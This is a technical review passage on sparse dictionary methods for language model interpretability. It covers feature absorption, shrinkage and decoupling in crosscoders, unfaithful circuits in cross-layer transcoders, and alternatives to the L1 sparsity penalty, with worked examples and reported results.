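In trained SAEs, Chanin and colleagues found somewhat more hedging in BatchTopK SAEs with a very low L0, but width had a much larger effect. In their first-letter experiments, the main latents of SAEs with a low L0 had high precision but low recall, so they were usually right when they fired but missed many words. With a high L0, the latents had high recall but low precision. The F1 score was highest at an L0 of about 25–50 in the first half of the model and 50–100 in the second, but the best value varied between letters, so no single L0 suits every feature.

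Allowing too many active latents can also reduce the number of features an SAE recovers. Tang and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on artificial data in which about ten of 1,000 features were active on each input. They counted a feature as recovered if its similarity to some encoder row was above 0.95. The SAEs recovered 100% of the features with k = 32 active latents, 93.9% with k = 64 and 86.7% with k = 128. When k is far above the true number of active features, the SAE can spread a feature over several latents without any penalty.

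### Zero error without recovery

Tang and colleagues show that perfect reconstruction doesn't identify the features. Their general definition of these methods has no sparsity penalty, and their proof considers inputs with one active feature each. The loss on these inputs is zero if and only if the dictionary reconstructs every feature's direction, and many dictionaries do so when there are more latents than features.

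For example, suppose the features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a ReLU SAE has three latents whose encoder and decoder directions are (0.71, 0.71), (0.71, −0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). When the input is (1, 0), the first two latents activate at 0.71 each, and their outputs add up to (1, 0). When the input is (0, 1), the first and third latents do the same, and their outputs add up to (0, 1). The reconstruction error is zero, but every latent is 45° away from the nearest feature.

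A sparsity penalty would rule out this dictionary, because it uses two latents with an L1 norm of 1.41, while the correct dictionary uses one latent with a norm of 1. This result is therefore weaker than the one for absorption, where the wrong dictionary has the lower loss even with the penalty.

Training can also stop at a dictionary that isn't the best one. In Tang and colleagues' example, the features are again (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the SAE has two latents and keeps only the larger activation. The first latent has encoder direction (1, 1) and decoder column (½, ½). The second has all-zero weights and is dead. Each feature activates the first latent at 1 and is reconstructed as (½, ½), with a squared error of ½. The total error over both features is 1, whereas the correct dictionary has an error of 0. The decoder gradients from the two inputs cancel, and the encoder gradient is zero because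 each residual is perpendicular to the decoder column, so gradient descent doesn't change the weights.

They prove that such points are common. For any grouping of features that some encoder can produce, if at least two features share a latent, there is a dictionary with that grouping and a positive error that changing only the encoder or only the decoder can't reduce, as long as the same latents fire on the same features. They call this a spurious partial minimum. Training won't necessarily get stuck there, because changing the encoder and decoder together might still lower the loss.

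In the two-feature example, turning the first latent's encoder and decoder together towards (1, 0) doesn't change the loss. A latent that represents only the first feature leaves an error of 0 on that feature and 1 on the other, for the same total of 1. The loss is too high because the second latent is dead, and until it becomes active, the mixed latent is no worse than a clean one.

Tang and colleagues use this to explain why resampling dead latents helps. In an SAE with 131,072 latents on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, resampling after 5,000 steps led to a lower final loss. This result supports their account of dead latents, but a lower loss does not show that the revived latents represent the right features.

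### How sparse the features have to be

These theorems replace the real loss with an approximation that ignores every input on which two or more features are active. If there are n features, each inactive with probability at least S, Tang and colleagues prove that the approximation differs from the real loss by at most

n²C(1 − S)²

where C is the largest squared error on any input. The proof requires 1 − S to be at most 1/n, which means at most one active feature per input on average.

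At that limit the bound equals C, which gives no information because both losses already lie between 0 and C. With an average of 0.1 active features per input, the bound falls to C/100, so the approximation is good only when most inputs contain no features. SAEs for language models typically have tens of active latents per token.

Tang and colleagues' artificial data are outside this range. With ten active features per input, the formula would give 100C, and only about one input in 2,300 has exactly one active feature. They acknowledge that their bounds may become much worse at realistic sparsity.

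Their explanation of absorption has a related problem. They show that if one latent can respond to all the children of a parent concept, there is also an encoder in which one child has its own latent and the first latent responds only to the other children. But if the parent has its own direction, as in the example with p and c, a child never occurs without the parent, so the approximate loss leaves out every input on which absorption could occur.

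### Feature anchoring

If many dictionaries fit equally well, knowing some of the features in advance should help. Tang and colleagues add a term to the loss that pulls the first k latents towards k known features:

λₐ Σᵢ (‖eᵢ − uᵢ‖² + ‖dᵢ − vᵢ‖²)

Here eᵢ and dᵢ are a latent's encoder row and decoder column, uᵢ and vᵢ are the known directions in the input and the target, and λₐ sets how strongly eᵢ and dᵢ are pulled toward uᵢ and vᵢ, respectively. They call this feature anchoring.

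They tested it on artificial data with 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, using dictionaries of 16,000 latents. The scores below cover only the features they did not use as anchors. The last column is the average similarity between each feature and its best-matching encoder row.

| Method | Recovered, without → with anchors | Average best match, without → with anchors |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0% → 0% | 0.205 → 0.246 |
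| JumpReLU SAE | 0% → 0% | 0.237 → 0.333 |
| TopK SAE | 84.9% → 87.6% | 0.983 → 0.986 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 84.8% → 89.4% | 0.981 → 0.988 |
| Transcoder | 23.6% → 25.1% | 0.838 → 0.838 |
| Crosscoder | 56.4% → 57.7% | 0.940 → 0.941 |

Anchoring helped most of these methods a little, but the choice of activation rule mattered far more. The scores for ReLU and JumpReLU are suspiciously low. If the encoder rows have length one, 16,000 random rows would score about 0.15, so the ReLU SAE did little better than chance. Conjecture's L1 SAEs did much better on artificial data, but their scores were based on decoder columns. Encoder rows can tilt away from their features, so a score based on them can miss features that the decoder has learned.

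Tang and colleagues also report inconsistent results for ReLU SAEs. On data with 800 features, they report that anchoring raised recovery from 0% to 100%, with an average best match of 0.436. But 100% recovery would mean every feature had a match above 0.95, so the average couldn't be 0.436. For 1,000 features, they report 85.5% recovery with anchoring, where the table above has 0%.

They also tried anchoring on CLIP's representations of photographs, using the average vector of each image category as a stand-in for a true feature. With 30 anchors, a TopK SAE's recovery rose from 0% to 24.1%, and its average best match rose from 0.517 to 0.851. Part of this gain may come from using category averages, which probably share a large common component, so a latent anchored to one would also resemble many others. Anchoring also needs features that researchers already know, whereas SAEs are usually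 trained to find unknown ones.

### Matryoshka SAEs

Bart Bussmann and colleagues proposed a label-free remedy for absorption. Their Matryoshka SAE sums the loss over nested parts of one dictionary. The first 128 latents, for example, must reconstruct the input on their own, as must the first 512, and so on up to the full dictionary.

In the example with p and c, suppose the inner level contains only the parent latent. On p + c, the faithful dictionary has an inner error of 1, because c is missing. With absorption, the parent latent is off, so p is missing too and the inner error is 2. When λ is below about 0.87, this extra error is larger than the reduction in the sparsity penalty, so the faithful dictionary has the lower loss.

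But the inner level is a very narrow SAE, and when a single latent represents both p and p + c, its direction includes some of the child's. Chanin and colleagues therefore argue that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging. Hedging adds some of the child's direction to the parent's encoder and absorption subtracts some, so their balance Matryoshka SAE multiplies each level's loss by a weight β to let the two effects cancel.

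They tested this with one parent feature, present on 25% of inputs, and three child features, each present on 15% of the inputs with the parent. The inner level again had one latent. With no weight on the inner level, the SAE absorbed the parent feature. When the inner level alone determined the first latent, that latent also picked up part of each child feature. At β = 0.25, the SAE learned all four features almost perfectly.

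On Gemma 2 2B, they trained SAEs with five levels and made each level's weight a fixed multiple of the next larger level's. A multiple of 0.75 beat both an ordinary SAE and an unweighted Matryoshka SAE on several measures, including how well single latents identify known concepts. Another measure, which tests whether removing latents can remove an unwanted association, improved at higher multiples, and they can't fully explain why. They also show that one weight per level can't always cancel both faults for every feature, and suggest learning a separate weight for each latent.

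## What goes wrong when one penalty covers several layers or models?

Fine-tuning turns a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model that answers users. To see what fine-tuning changes, researchers can train one crosscoder on both models, giving each latent one decoder column per model. If a latent's base column has length zero, the latent doesn't help reconstruct the base model's activations, so fine-tuning appears to have added its concept.

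In 2024, Lindsey and colleagues tried this on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The relative lengths of the columns split the one million latents into three clear groups. Most were shared by both models, and between four and five thousand were specific to each. They took the model-specific latents to be features that the model had learned or forgotten during fine-tuning, although they couldn't readily interpret most of them.

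Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, argue that the L1 penalty can produce such groups by itself. If dᵢᵇ and dᵢᶜ are a latent's columns for the base and chat models, the penalty is

λ Σᵢ fᵢ(‖dᵢᵇ‖ + ‖dᵢᶜ‖)

It can hide a concept's presence in the base model in two ways, which they call complete shrinkage and latent decoupling.

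### Complete shrinkage

Suppose a latent's activation f follows the strength of a concept in the chat model, and the base model represents the same concept at β times that strength. The base column should then have length β. If it has length s instead, the base model's share of the average loss is

(β − s)² E[f²] + λs E[f]

where E stands for the average over inputs. Setting the derivative to zero gives

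s = β − λE[f] / (2E[f²])

or s = 0 if this is negative. How often the latent fires makes no difference, because it changes both averages by the same factor.

If the concept always has the same strength when present, the formula reduces to ordinary shrinkage, which subtracts λ/2 from the latent's contribution to each model. The smaller contribution loses a larger share, so the two models look more different than they are. Here are some examples at λ = 0.4.

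| Strength in chat model | Strength in base model | True ratio, base to chat | Fitted contributions, chat and base | Fitted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 25% | 1.8 and 0.3 | 17% |
| 1.0 | 0.4 | 40% | 0.8 and 0.2 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 40% | 0.3 and 0 | 0% |

Minder and colleagues classify a latent as chat-only if their measure of relative length is at least 0.9, which means the base column is at most a fifth as long as the chat column. The first and third concepts meet this threshold under the fitted ratios, but none of the three does under the true ratios.

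### Latent decoupling

A crosscoder can also represent one shared concept with two latents, one for each model. Suppose both models represent the concept along a direction of length one, at strength α. A shared latent has two columns of length one, so its penalty is 2λα. Two model-specific latents have one such column each and a penalty of λα each, for the same total. The reconstruction is also the same, so both solutions have the same L1 loss, although using two latents raises L0 from 1 to 2.

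The copies can even have an advantage if the models use the concept on partly different inputs. Suppose the concept has strength 1 in both models on 6% of tokens, in only the chat model on 3%, and in only the base model on 1%. A faithful dictionary needs three latents, one for each case, but two copies reconstruct everything just as well.

| Dictionary | Latents needed | Activity per 100 tokens, weighted by column length | Active latents per 100 tokens |
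|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, chat-only and base-only | 3 | 16 | 10 |
| One copy for each model | 2 | 16 | 16 |

The L1 penalty is the same for both dictionaries, but the one with copies has a latent free to represent something else. The chat model's copy has no column for the base model, yet the base model also represents the concept on two-thirds of the tokens where that copy fires.

### Latent scaling

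To detect both faults, Minder and colleagues check whether a chat-only latent could help to reconstruct the base model after all. Their method, latent scaling, borrows the idea of rescaling a trained latent from Wright and Sharkey's repair for shrinkage. It takes the latent's activations and chat column as given, and finds the multiple of them that best fits a set of target vectors y:

β = Σ f (dᶜ · y) / (‖dᶜ‖² Σ f²)

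where the sums run over inputs. They calculate β for the base model's activation vectors and for the chat model's, and divide the first by the second. A ratio near 0 means that the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it equally. For the chat copy in the last example, the ratio is two-thirds.

This ratio alone can't be used to tell which fault occurred. Complete shrinkage leaves the concept in the base model's residual, whereas in latent decoupling other latents supply it in the base model's reconstruction. Minder and colleagues therefore repeat the calculation with residuals as targets to get an error ratio, and with reconstructions as targets to get a reconstruction ratio. For the error ratio, they first remove the latent's own contribution from the reconstruction. They accept a latent as truly chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2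 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. These cutoffs are somewhat arbitrary, and a latent could pass the second even if its concept is present in the base model nearly half the time.

They applied the test to two crosscoders trained on layer 13 activations from the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, one with an L1 penalty and one with BatchTopK. Both had about 100 active latents per token. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only latents, but fewer than half passed the test. Many had reconstruction ratios as high as those of shared latents, which suggests decoupling, and some had error ratios of up to about 0.5, which suggests shrinkage.

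The BatchTopK crosscoder had fewer chat-only latents, but most of them passed. Their error ratios were nearly zero, and their reconstruction ratios did not overlap with those of shared latents. To compare absolute numbers, Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents whose chat columns were longest relative to their base columns. More of these passed than L1 latents at every cutoff they applied to the two ratios. The results were similar on Llama 3 chat models and on models fine-tuned for reasoning and medicine.

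BatchTopK helps because it doesn't penalize the length of a column, so it doesn't push a useful base column to zero. It also limits the number of active latents, so two copies use two places where a shared latent would use one.

The L1 crosscoder also contained direct evidence of decoupling. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of latents, one chat-only and one base-only, whose columns had a cosine above 0.9. They found none in a similar search of the BatchTopK crosscoder. But 109 pairs can account for only a small part of the 3,176 latents, so decoupling must usually involve several base latents rather than a single matching one. About 60% of the pairs also fired mainly in different contexts, so in those cases the two models may use the same direction for different purposes.

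### Do the chat-specific latents change behaviour?

A latent can pass these tests and still have no effect on how the chat model behaves. Minder and colleagues therefore took the base model's activation vector, added the chat contributions of a chosen set of latents, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then used KL divergence to measure how far the resulting next-token probabilities were from the chat model's own. Adding a useful set of latents should reduce this divergence.

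Using all the latents reduced the divergence by 59% over full responses and by 78% over the first nine scored tokens, with almost no difference between the two crosscoders. Both crosscoders therefore capture about the same amount of the change in behaviour, but it is easy to find only in BatchTopK. Minder and colleagues split the BatchTopK crosscoder's 3,176 latents into halves by relative column length. Over those nine tokens, the more chat-specific half reduced the divergence by 50% and the other half by 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the half ranked as more chat-specific by this measure did no better than the other half. When they ranked the L1 latents by latent scaling instead, the best half nearly matched BatchTopK's best half.

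The latents that BatchTopK found were also easy to interpret. One responds to requests for harmful instructions, another to false statements by the user, and another to questions about Gemma's own experiences. In the L1 crosscoder, the latents most affected by the two faults were the hardest to explain, which may be part of the reason why Lindsey and colleagues could make little sense of most of theirs. (Nobody has applied latent scaling to the Claude crosscoder in public, so the share of its model-specific latents that are artefacts is unknown.)

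Even the better crosscoder misses a lot. Over full responses, swapping in its reconstruction of the chat model's activations reduced the divergence slightly less than swapping in the part it failed to reconstruct. 40% of the chat-only latents fire mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Copying the chat model's activations at these tokens alone reduced the divergence at least as much as adding the more chat-specific half of the latents.

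BatchTopK has a bias of its own, towards shared latents. A latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model is chosen over one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model, because it reduces the total error by 1.2. Minder and colleagues tried to remove this bias by selecting latents separately for each model. The crosscoder then had more chat-only latents, but it also had more decoupling, and the number of latents that passed the tests did not increase. No version of the crosscoder can distinguish a new concept from an old one that the chat model uses on new inputs, because each latent has only one activation for both models.

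Researchers who compare models have largely followed the advice to drop L1. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) uses BatchTopK because of shrinkage and decoupling, and *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses it with k = 200 to compare Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3-8B, which come from different developers. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) also reserves some latents for shared concepts. These latents have the same column in both models and only 10–20% of the usual sparsity penalty, so splitting a shared concept into two copies incurs a larger penalty than using one shared latent. The identical columns fit poorly if a concept is much weaker in one model, since another latent then has to correct the difference.

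### Summing the lengths or stacking the columns

Both faults depend on adding the columns' lengths. If the penalty used the length of the stacked column instead, it would be

λ Σᵢ fᵢ √(‖dᵢᵇ‖² + ‖dᵢᶜ‖²)

For a concept of constant strength, penalizing the joint L2 norm of a latent's two decoder columns shrinks both contributions by the same proportion. At λ = 0.4, strengths of 0.5 and 0.2 become 0.31 and 0.13. The ratio stays at 40%, so the base model's column can't reach zero unless the other column does too. The penalty is also lower for a shared latent with two columns of length one (1.41λα) than for two separate copies (2λα).

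A latent that writes equally to all m layers or models has a weighted activity of m under the summed penalty and √m under the stacked one. For 17 layers, these are 17 and 4.1. Separate latents for each layer would total 17 under either penalty. Sharing one latent across layers therefore lowers the stacked penalty but leaves the summed penalty unchanged.

The stacked penalty favours a single latent even when the columns represent different things. If a feature in an early layer and another in a later layer always fire together, one latent can reconstruct both at a lower penalty than two could. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), the network may compute the later feature from the earlier one, in which case merging them removes that step from the description.

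Even without such merging, the lengths of a crosscoder's columns can mislead about which layers a latent depends on. *fmxcoders* reports that standard crosscoders have columns of similar length in every layer, although only one or two layers effectively determine each latent's activation. It attributes this to the structure of crosscoders, not the penalty.

### A transcoder that skips a step

Lange, Dearstyne and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a small network in which they could check every step. It has four inputs, each +1 or −1, and decides whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. Four neurons in the first layer compare the inputs:

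ReLU(a − b − 1), ReLU(b − a − 1), ReLU(c − d − 1), ReLU(d − c − 1)

A single neuron in the second layer adds their outputs, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. It outputs 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise.

Lange and colleagues trained a CLT with 32 JumpReLU latents per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With a strong enough penalty, it reconstructed both layers perfectly without ever using a second-layer latent. Four of its first-layer latents each activated on one of the four input combinations for which the answer is yes, and wrote the answer directly into the second layer's output. Four others activated on inputs for which a pair didn't differ. The CLT had in effect learned a lookup table. Separate transcoders for each layer also reconstructed everything perfectly, but their second-layer latents took the first layer's results as input, as the real neuron does.

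In the circuit drawn from the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), the second layer computes nothing from the first layer's results. But removing the second-layer neuron from the real network, or cutting the connection between the layers, stops the network from giving the right answer. Lange and colleagues call the CLT's circuit unfaithful because it produces the right outputs by the wrong steps.

Once a first-layer latent is active, giving it a second column adds little to its penalty. If each column has length one, using one latent for both layers gives a weighted activity of 1.41, while using a latent in each layer gives 2. Lange and colleagues propose replacing the stacked length with the summed length. Both solutions then have a weighted activity of 2, so the penalty no longer favors the single-latent shortcut, but it doesn't favor the real circuit either.

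The size of the dictionary limits such shortcuts. If the network had to check ten pairs instead of two, a table with one latent for every successful combination would need 1,024 latents, while the two-step circuit would need 21 neurons. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that lookup tables may be impractical for many computations in a real model.

### Do real transcoders skip steps?

Nobody knows the true circuits in real language models, so the evidence there is indirect. Lange and colleagues trained a CLT on GPT-2 small and found that the first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers. When they trained a separate transcoder for each layer under matching conditions, the counts were similar across layers. This fits their theory, but a perfectly faithful CLT could show the same pattern, because a feature that persists through many layers needs a latent only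 where it first appears.

They also traced the influence of latents on Gemma 2 2B's most likely next token. With a CLT, nearly all of the influence came from latents in the first two layers, whereas with per-layer transcoders it built up steadily across the model. The two sets of transcoders came from different research groups, so other differences in training could have contributed to this result.

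Lange and colleagues' most detailed example is the MIT software licence, where Gemma predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The per-layer transcoders have latents that respond to lists of present-tense verbs. These latents fired on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls. Pushing their activations in the opposite direction changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The researchers found no equivalent latents in the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose circuit led almost directly from the early tokens to the answer. The per-layer transcoders suggest that the model combines general grammar with some memorisation, while the CLT suggests pure memorisation.

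The experiment on the invented licence is good evidence that Gemma has a general representation of such verbs, but it doesn't establish how much Gemma relies on that representation when reciting the real licence. Lange and colleagues accept that the CLT could be right about this case. Per-layer transcoders are also an imperfect reference, because an ordinary transcoder can match a layer's output through a different mechanism from the layer's own. A toy example on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread shows this with a network that computes absolute values.

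One reader of the original post argued that unfaithful circuits matter only if they lead to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested testing the toy CLT on inputs other than +1 and −1. Lange agreed that the test would be useful, but said that two different algorithms can give the same output on every input, so correct predictions don't prove that a circuit is faithful. Another reader thought that the licence example might show only that this particular CLT had missed one feature.

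One test of the summed penalty on CLTs for Qwen 3 found little change in how the active latents were spread across layers. One likely reason is the tanh in the usual CLT penalty. Once the tanh has levelled off for a strong latent, writing to more layers adds little to the penalty, whether or not the lengths of the decoder columns are summed.

Lange and colleagues also suggest letting each latent write only to the next few layers, which would rule out the longest shortcuts and reduce the computation needed for training. Lindsey and colleagues had tried similar windows of layers in crosscoders. The loss changed steadily with the window's width, and no width gave an especially good balance between accuracy and computation. They had also warned in 2024 that circuits drawn from latents spanning several layers probably differ from the model's own causal steps.

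### One budget for 36 layers

A CLT also has to divide its active latents between layers. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of doing this on Qwen3-8B-Base, a 36-layer model. Each CLT had 32,768 latents per layer and trained on 3.2 billion tokens.

Per-Layer TopK keeps the ten strongest latents in every layer. Cross-Layer TopK ranks the latents of all layers together and keeps the 360 strongest for each token, measuring strength as the activation times the length of the stacked decoder column. Cross-Layer BatchTopK also applies the limit across all the tokens in a batch, rather than to each token separately. The fourth method uses JumpReLU with a penalty based on how far the number of active latents is from a target of 360.

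| Method | Active latents per token | Variance unexplained | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 41.2% |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.64% | 3.0% |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 3.2% |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK, during training | 360 | 26.98% | 3.0% |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK, at inference | 289 | 29.04% | not reported |

JumpReLU did worst despite using the most latents. Its penalty is λ(2/T)(L0 − T)², where T is the target number of active latents, so each additional active latent raises the penalty by about 4λ(L0 − T)/T. With the λ of 5 that Zhuo and colleagues used, this increase is 5.1 when 452 latents are active but zero at the target of 360. Near the target, the penalty is too weak to outweigh the reduction in reconstruction error from activating more latents, so the number of active latents settles above the target. A larger λ can make this number fall too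 quickly early in training, which causes many latents to die.

The gap between 41.2% and 3% dead latents reflects more than the activation rule. The TopK methods used AuxK and gradually reduced their budget from 3,600 to 360, while JumpReLU used a different auxiliary loss. Zhuo and colleagues also found JumpReLU sensitive to λ, so better tuning might leave it with fewer dead latents.

BatchTopK had the lowest error during training but lost its advantage at inference, where each latent needs a fixed threshold because there is no batch to select from. Zhuo and colleagues took the latent's smallest selected activation in each batch where it fired and set the threshold to the average. Suppose a rare latent fires once in each of three batches, at 1, 3 and 8. Its threshold is then 4, which would block two of those three firings. A common latent fires many times per batch, so its smallest selected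 activation is usually close to the real cutoff.

This bias explains why the average number of active latents fell from 360 to 289, but that drop explains only part of the higher error. Zhuo and colleagues found that the error of Cross-Layer TopK is proportional to the budget to the power −0.13. If BatchTopK's error scales the same way, it would be about 27.8% with 289 active latents, but it was 29.04%. The thresholds probably also turn off the wrong latents. A single threshold for the whole dictionary, as in Minder and colleagues' crosscoder, would avoid this bias against rare latents.

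Sharing the budget across layers helped because some layers are much harder to reconstruct than others. With ten latents in every layer, the unexplained variance was about 5–12% in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15–19 and under 4% in the last. Cross-Layer TopK used 12–14 latents in most of layers 10–22 and 0.9 in the last layer. Compared with Per-Layer TopK, it reconstructed the first 27 layers better and the last nine up to 2.2 percentage points worse. JumpReLU's distribution of latents was similar but more uneven, ranging from 1.35 to 28.49 per layer.

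The number of latents in a layer is therefore a poor guide to how much that layer computes. Layer 3 received 13.8 latents even though it is easy to reconstruct. Zhuo and colleagues link this to Lange and colleagues' argument that early latents can write to all later layers with little extra sparsity penalty. TopK makes the extra penalty even smaller, since a latent counts only once toward the limit on active latents, however many layers it writes to. A longer stacked column also improves the latent's chance of selection.

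Zhuo and colleagues also report that Cross-Layer TopK gives more complete circuits. Over 100 prompts, the share of influence on the model's answer that passed only through latents, not reconstruction errors, was 0.617 for Cross-Layer TopK, 0.589 for JumpReLU and 0.577 for Per-Layer TopK. This score measures how much of the CLT's own circuit a researcher can inspect, not whether the original model follows the same steps. Lange and colleagues' toy CLT has no reconstruction error, so it would score a perfect 1 even though its circuit leaves out the second layer's computation.

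## What is gained and lost when the L1 penalty is replaced?

The L1 penalty shrinks the activation of every active latent, and in crosscoders it can hide a concept that two models share. Since early 2024, researchers have looked for ways to get sparse codes without these side effects. Some changed only the shape of the penalty. Others gave each latent a threshold, or dropped the penalty and fixed the number of active latents. Most replacements reconstruct better than L1 at the same L0, but several also produce latents that fire on a large share of tokens.

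### One latent under different rules

Suppose a latent's decoder column has length one and is at right angles to all the others, and z is the target's projection onto it. If P(f) is the penalty on an activation f, an active latent has the lowest loss at

f = z − P′(f)/2

where P′ is the slope of P. Shrinkage is therefore half the slope of the penalty at the latent's final strength. The L1 penalty has a slope of λ at every strength. A count has a slope of zero once the latent is on, and other penalties lie in between.

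The table gives the best activation under four penalties, all with λ = 4, and the output of TopK. A TopK latent fires only if its pre-activation exceeds the kth-largest among the other latents. This cutoff changes from input to input, so the table has two examples.

| Projection z | L1, 4f | Lp, 4f^0.2 | Tanh, 4 tanh(f) | Count (JumpReLU) | TopK, cutoff 1 | TopK, cutoff 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
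| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.29 | 2.44 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 4.89 | 5.00 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A ReLU encoder can produce the L1 column exactly, with a bias of −2. It can't produce the next two columns, because the best activation there jumps from zero to a large value, while a ReLU's output rises from zero in a straight line. If the output is 0 at z = 1.5 and 5 at z = 5, it can be at most 1.43 at z = 2.5. Changing the penalty without changing the activation function therefore solves only part of the problem.

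Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe the same difficulty in terms of the encoder in their work on JumpReLU. A latent's pre-activation is often slightly positive when its feature is absent, so a ReLU latent activates when it shouldn't. Training can prevent this by lowering the latent's bias, but that also lowers its activation when the feature is present. JumpReLU uses a separate threshold, which removes the false activations without shrinking the real ones.

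### Softer penalties

The interpretability team behind Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) kept the ReLU and tried the penalty

(A/B) tanh(Bf)

Like the tanh penalty in the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) described earlier, this penalty acts on weak latents much like an L1 penalty (here with λ = A) but hardly shrinks strong ones, because its curve flattens.

The new SAEs achieved a better trade-off between L0 and the accuracy of the model's predictions than SAEs trained with L1, often by a wide margin. But their latents were much harder to interpret. Anthropic traced this to latents that fired very often, some on more than 10% of tokens. The researchers varied A and B over a wide range and tried small changes to the SAE, but neither fixed the problem, so they set the penalty aside.

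The team had no firm explanation for why frequent latents survived. If they survived only because the total push towards zero was too weak, a large enough penalty should have eliminated them, but it didn't. The flat part of the penalty curve may be partly responsible. With B = 1, the slope at an activation of 5 is 0.0002 times A, so even a hundredfold increase in A barely affects a latent that always fires strongly. But the team also tried a smaller B, which moves the flat part to higher activations.

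In contrast, *Experiments with an alternative method to promote sparsity in sparse autoencoders* found no high-frequency latents with a tanh penalty on GPT-2 small, although tanh worked less well than another smooth approximation to the number of active latents. One SAE trained with that other penalty averaged 13.8 active latents with a mean squared error of 0.00078, compared with 14.6 and 0.0011 for an L1 SAE. It had 94 dead latents out of 24,576, while the L1 SAE had 3,777.

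The new loss also contained a term that discourages latents from firing too rarely, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. Removing this term left at least half of the latents dead and raised the error several times over, much as with L1 alone. Combining the term with L1 gave an error similar to that of the full new loss but about twice the L0. The smoother penalty seems to have improved sparsity, while the extra term prevented latents from dying. Some latents in these SAEs fired very often, including one that fired on 99% of tokens. Several of the other frequent latents tracked a token's position in the text, so a latent that fires often isn't always meaningless.

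The penalty can also move gradually from the sum towards the count. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* introduced p-annealing, which uses

λ Σᵢ fᵢᵖ

and lowers p from 1 to 0.2 during training. At p = 1 this is the L1 penalty, and as p approaches zero it approaches a count. Starting with a small p doesn't work as well, because the penalty is no longer convex and training tends to get stuck in poor solutions.

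The researchers also have to adjust λ as p falls. An activation of 0.1 contributes 0.1 to the sum at p = 1 but 0.63 at p = 0.2, so a λ that suits the end of training is much too small at the start. After each change in p, they multiply λ by the ratio of the old sum to the new one, both computed on recent batches, which keeps the total penalty about the same.

Karvonen et al. tested p-annealed SAEs on models that play chess and Othello, where the true state of the board is known. For each property, such as "there is a knight on f3", they recorded the F1 score of the latent that detected it best. On average, p-annealed SAEs scored higher than L1 SAEs and about as well as Gated SAEs, which take more computation to train. P-annealed SAEs also had much less shrinkage than L1 SAEs, but in some cases Gated SAEs preserved the model's predictions better. The Gated SAEs were trained to minimise the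 squared length of the residual and the others to minimise the length itself, so the methods differed in more than how they encouraged sparsity.

No method came close to finding every property. The best average score for the positions of chess pieces was 0.48, compared with 0.98 for linear probes trained on labelled boards.

### Gated SAEs

The Gated SAE, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues designed to separate the selection of latents from their sizes, computes two numbers for each latent. Leaving out the subtraction of b, they are

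gᵢ = eᵢ · x + aᵢ

fᵢ = **1**[gᵢ > 0] · ReLU(sᵢ eᵢ · x + mᵢ)

The gate gᵢ determines whether the latent is on, and fᵢ is its activation. Both use the encoder direction eᵢ, but the activation has its own scale sᵢ and offset mᵢ. For example, suppose eᵢ · x = 5, aᵢ = −2, sᵢ = 1 and mᵢ = 0. The gate is then 3, so the latent is on, and its activation is 5. With these parameters, the latent turns on when eᵢ · x exceeds 2 and has no shrinkage above that point, like a JumpReLU latent with a threshold of 2.

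Training the gate requires an auxiliary term. The full loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ ReLU(gᵢ) + ‖x − x̂ᵍ‖²

where x̂ᵍ is a second reconstruction that uses ReLU(gᵢ) in place of fᵢ. The first term can't train the gate, because the step from off to on has no slope. With only the penalty acting on it, every gate would close. The third term keeps a gate open when its latent helps to reconstruct the input.

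The gates still shrink, so the second reconstruction is too small. To stop this from distorting the dictionary, Rajamanoharan and colleagues computed that reconstruction with a frozen copy of the decoder. Results got worse when they let the third loss term update the decoder. Giving the gate and the activation separate encoder directions didn't help.

The second reconstruction increases the computation in a training step by up to 50%, so each Gated SAE was compared with an L1 SAE that had 50% more latents. At many sites in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B, the Gated SAE preserved the model's predictions equally well with half as many active latents. Gated SAEs also showed little shrinkage in the one-layer model and Pythia-2.8B, where γ was close to 1.

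Interpretability hardly changed. Raters judged 342 latents without knowing which kind of SAE each came from. On a scale from 0 to 2, the Gated latents averaged 0.13 higher, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26.

Part of the gain in sparsity may be achievable without replacing the L1 penalty. L1 SAEs have many weak activations that add to L0 but contribute little to the reconstruction, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledge that deleting them after training could narrow the gap. Gao and colleagues found that training with a low L1 penalty and then applying TopK or a threshold sometimes works better than training with a higher penalty.

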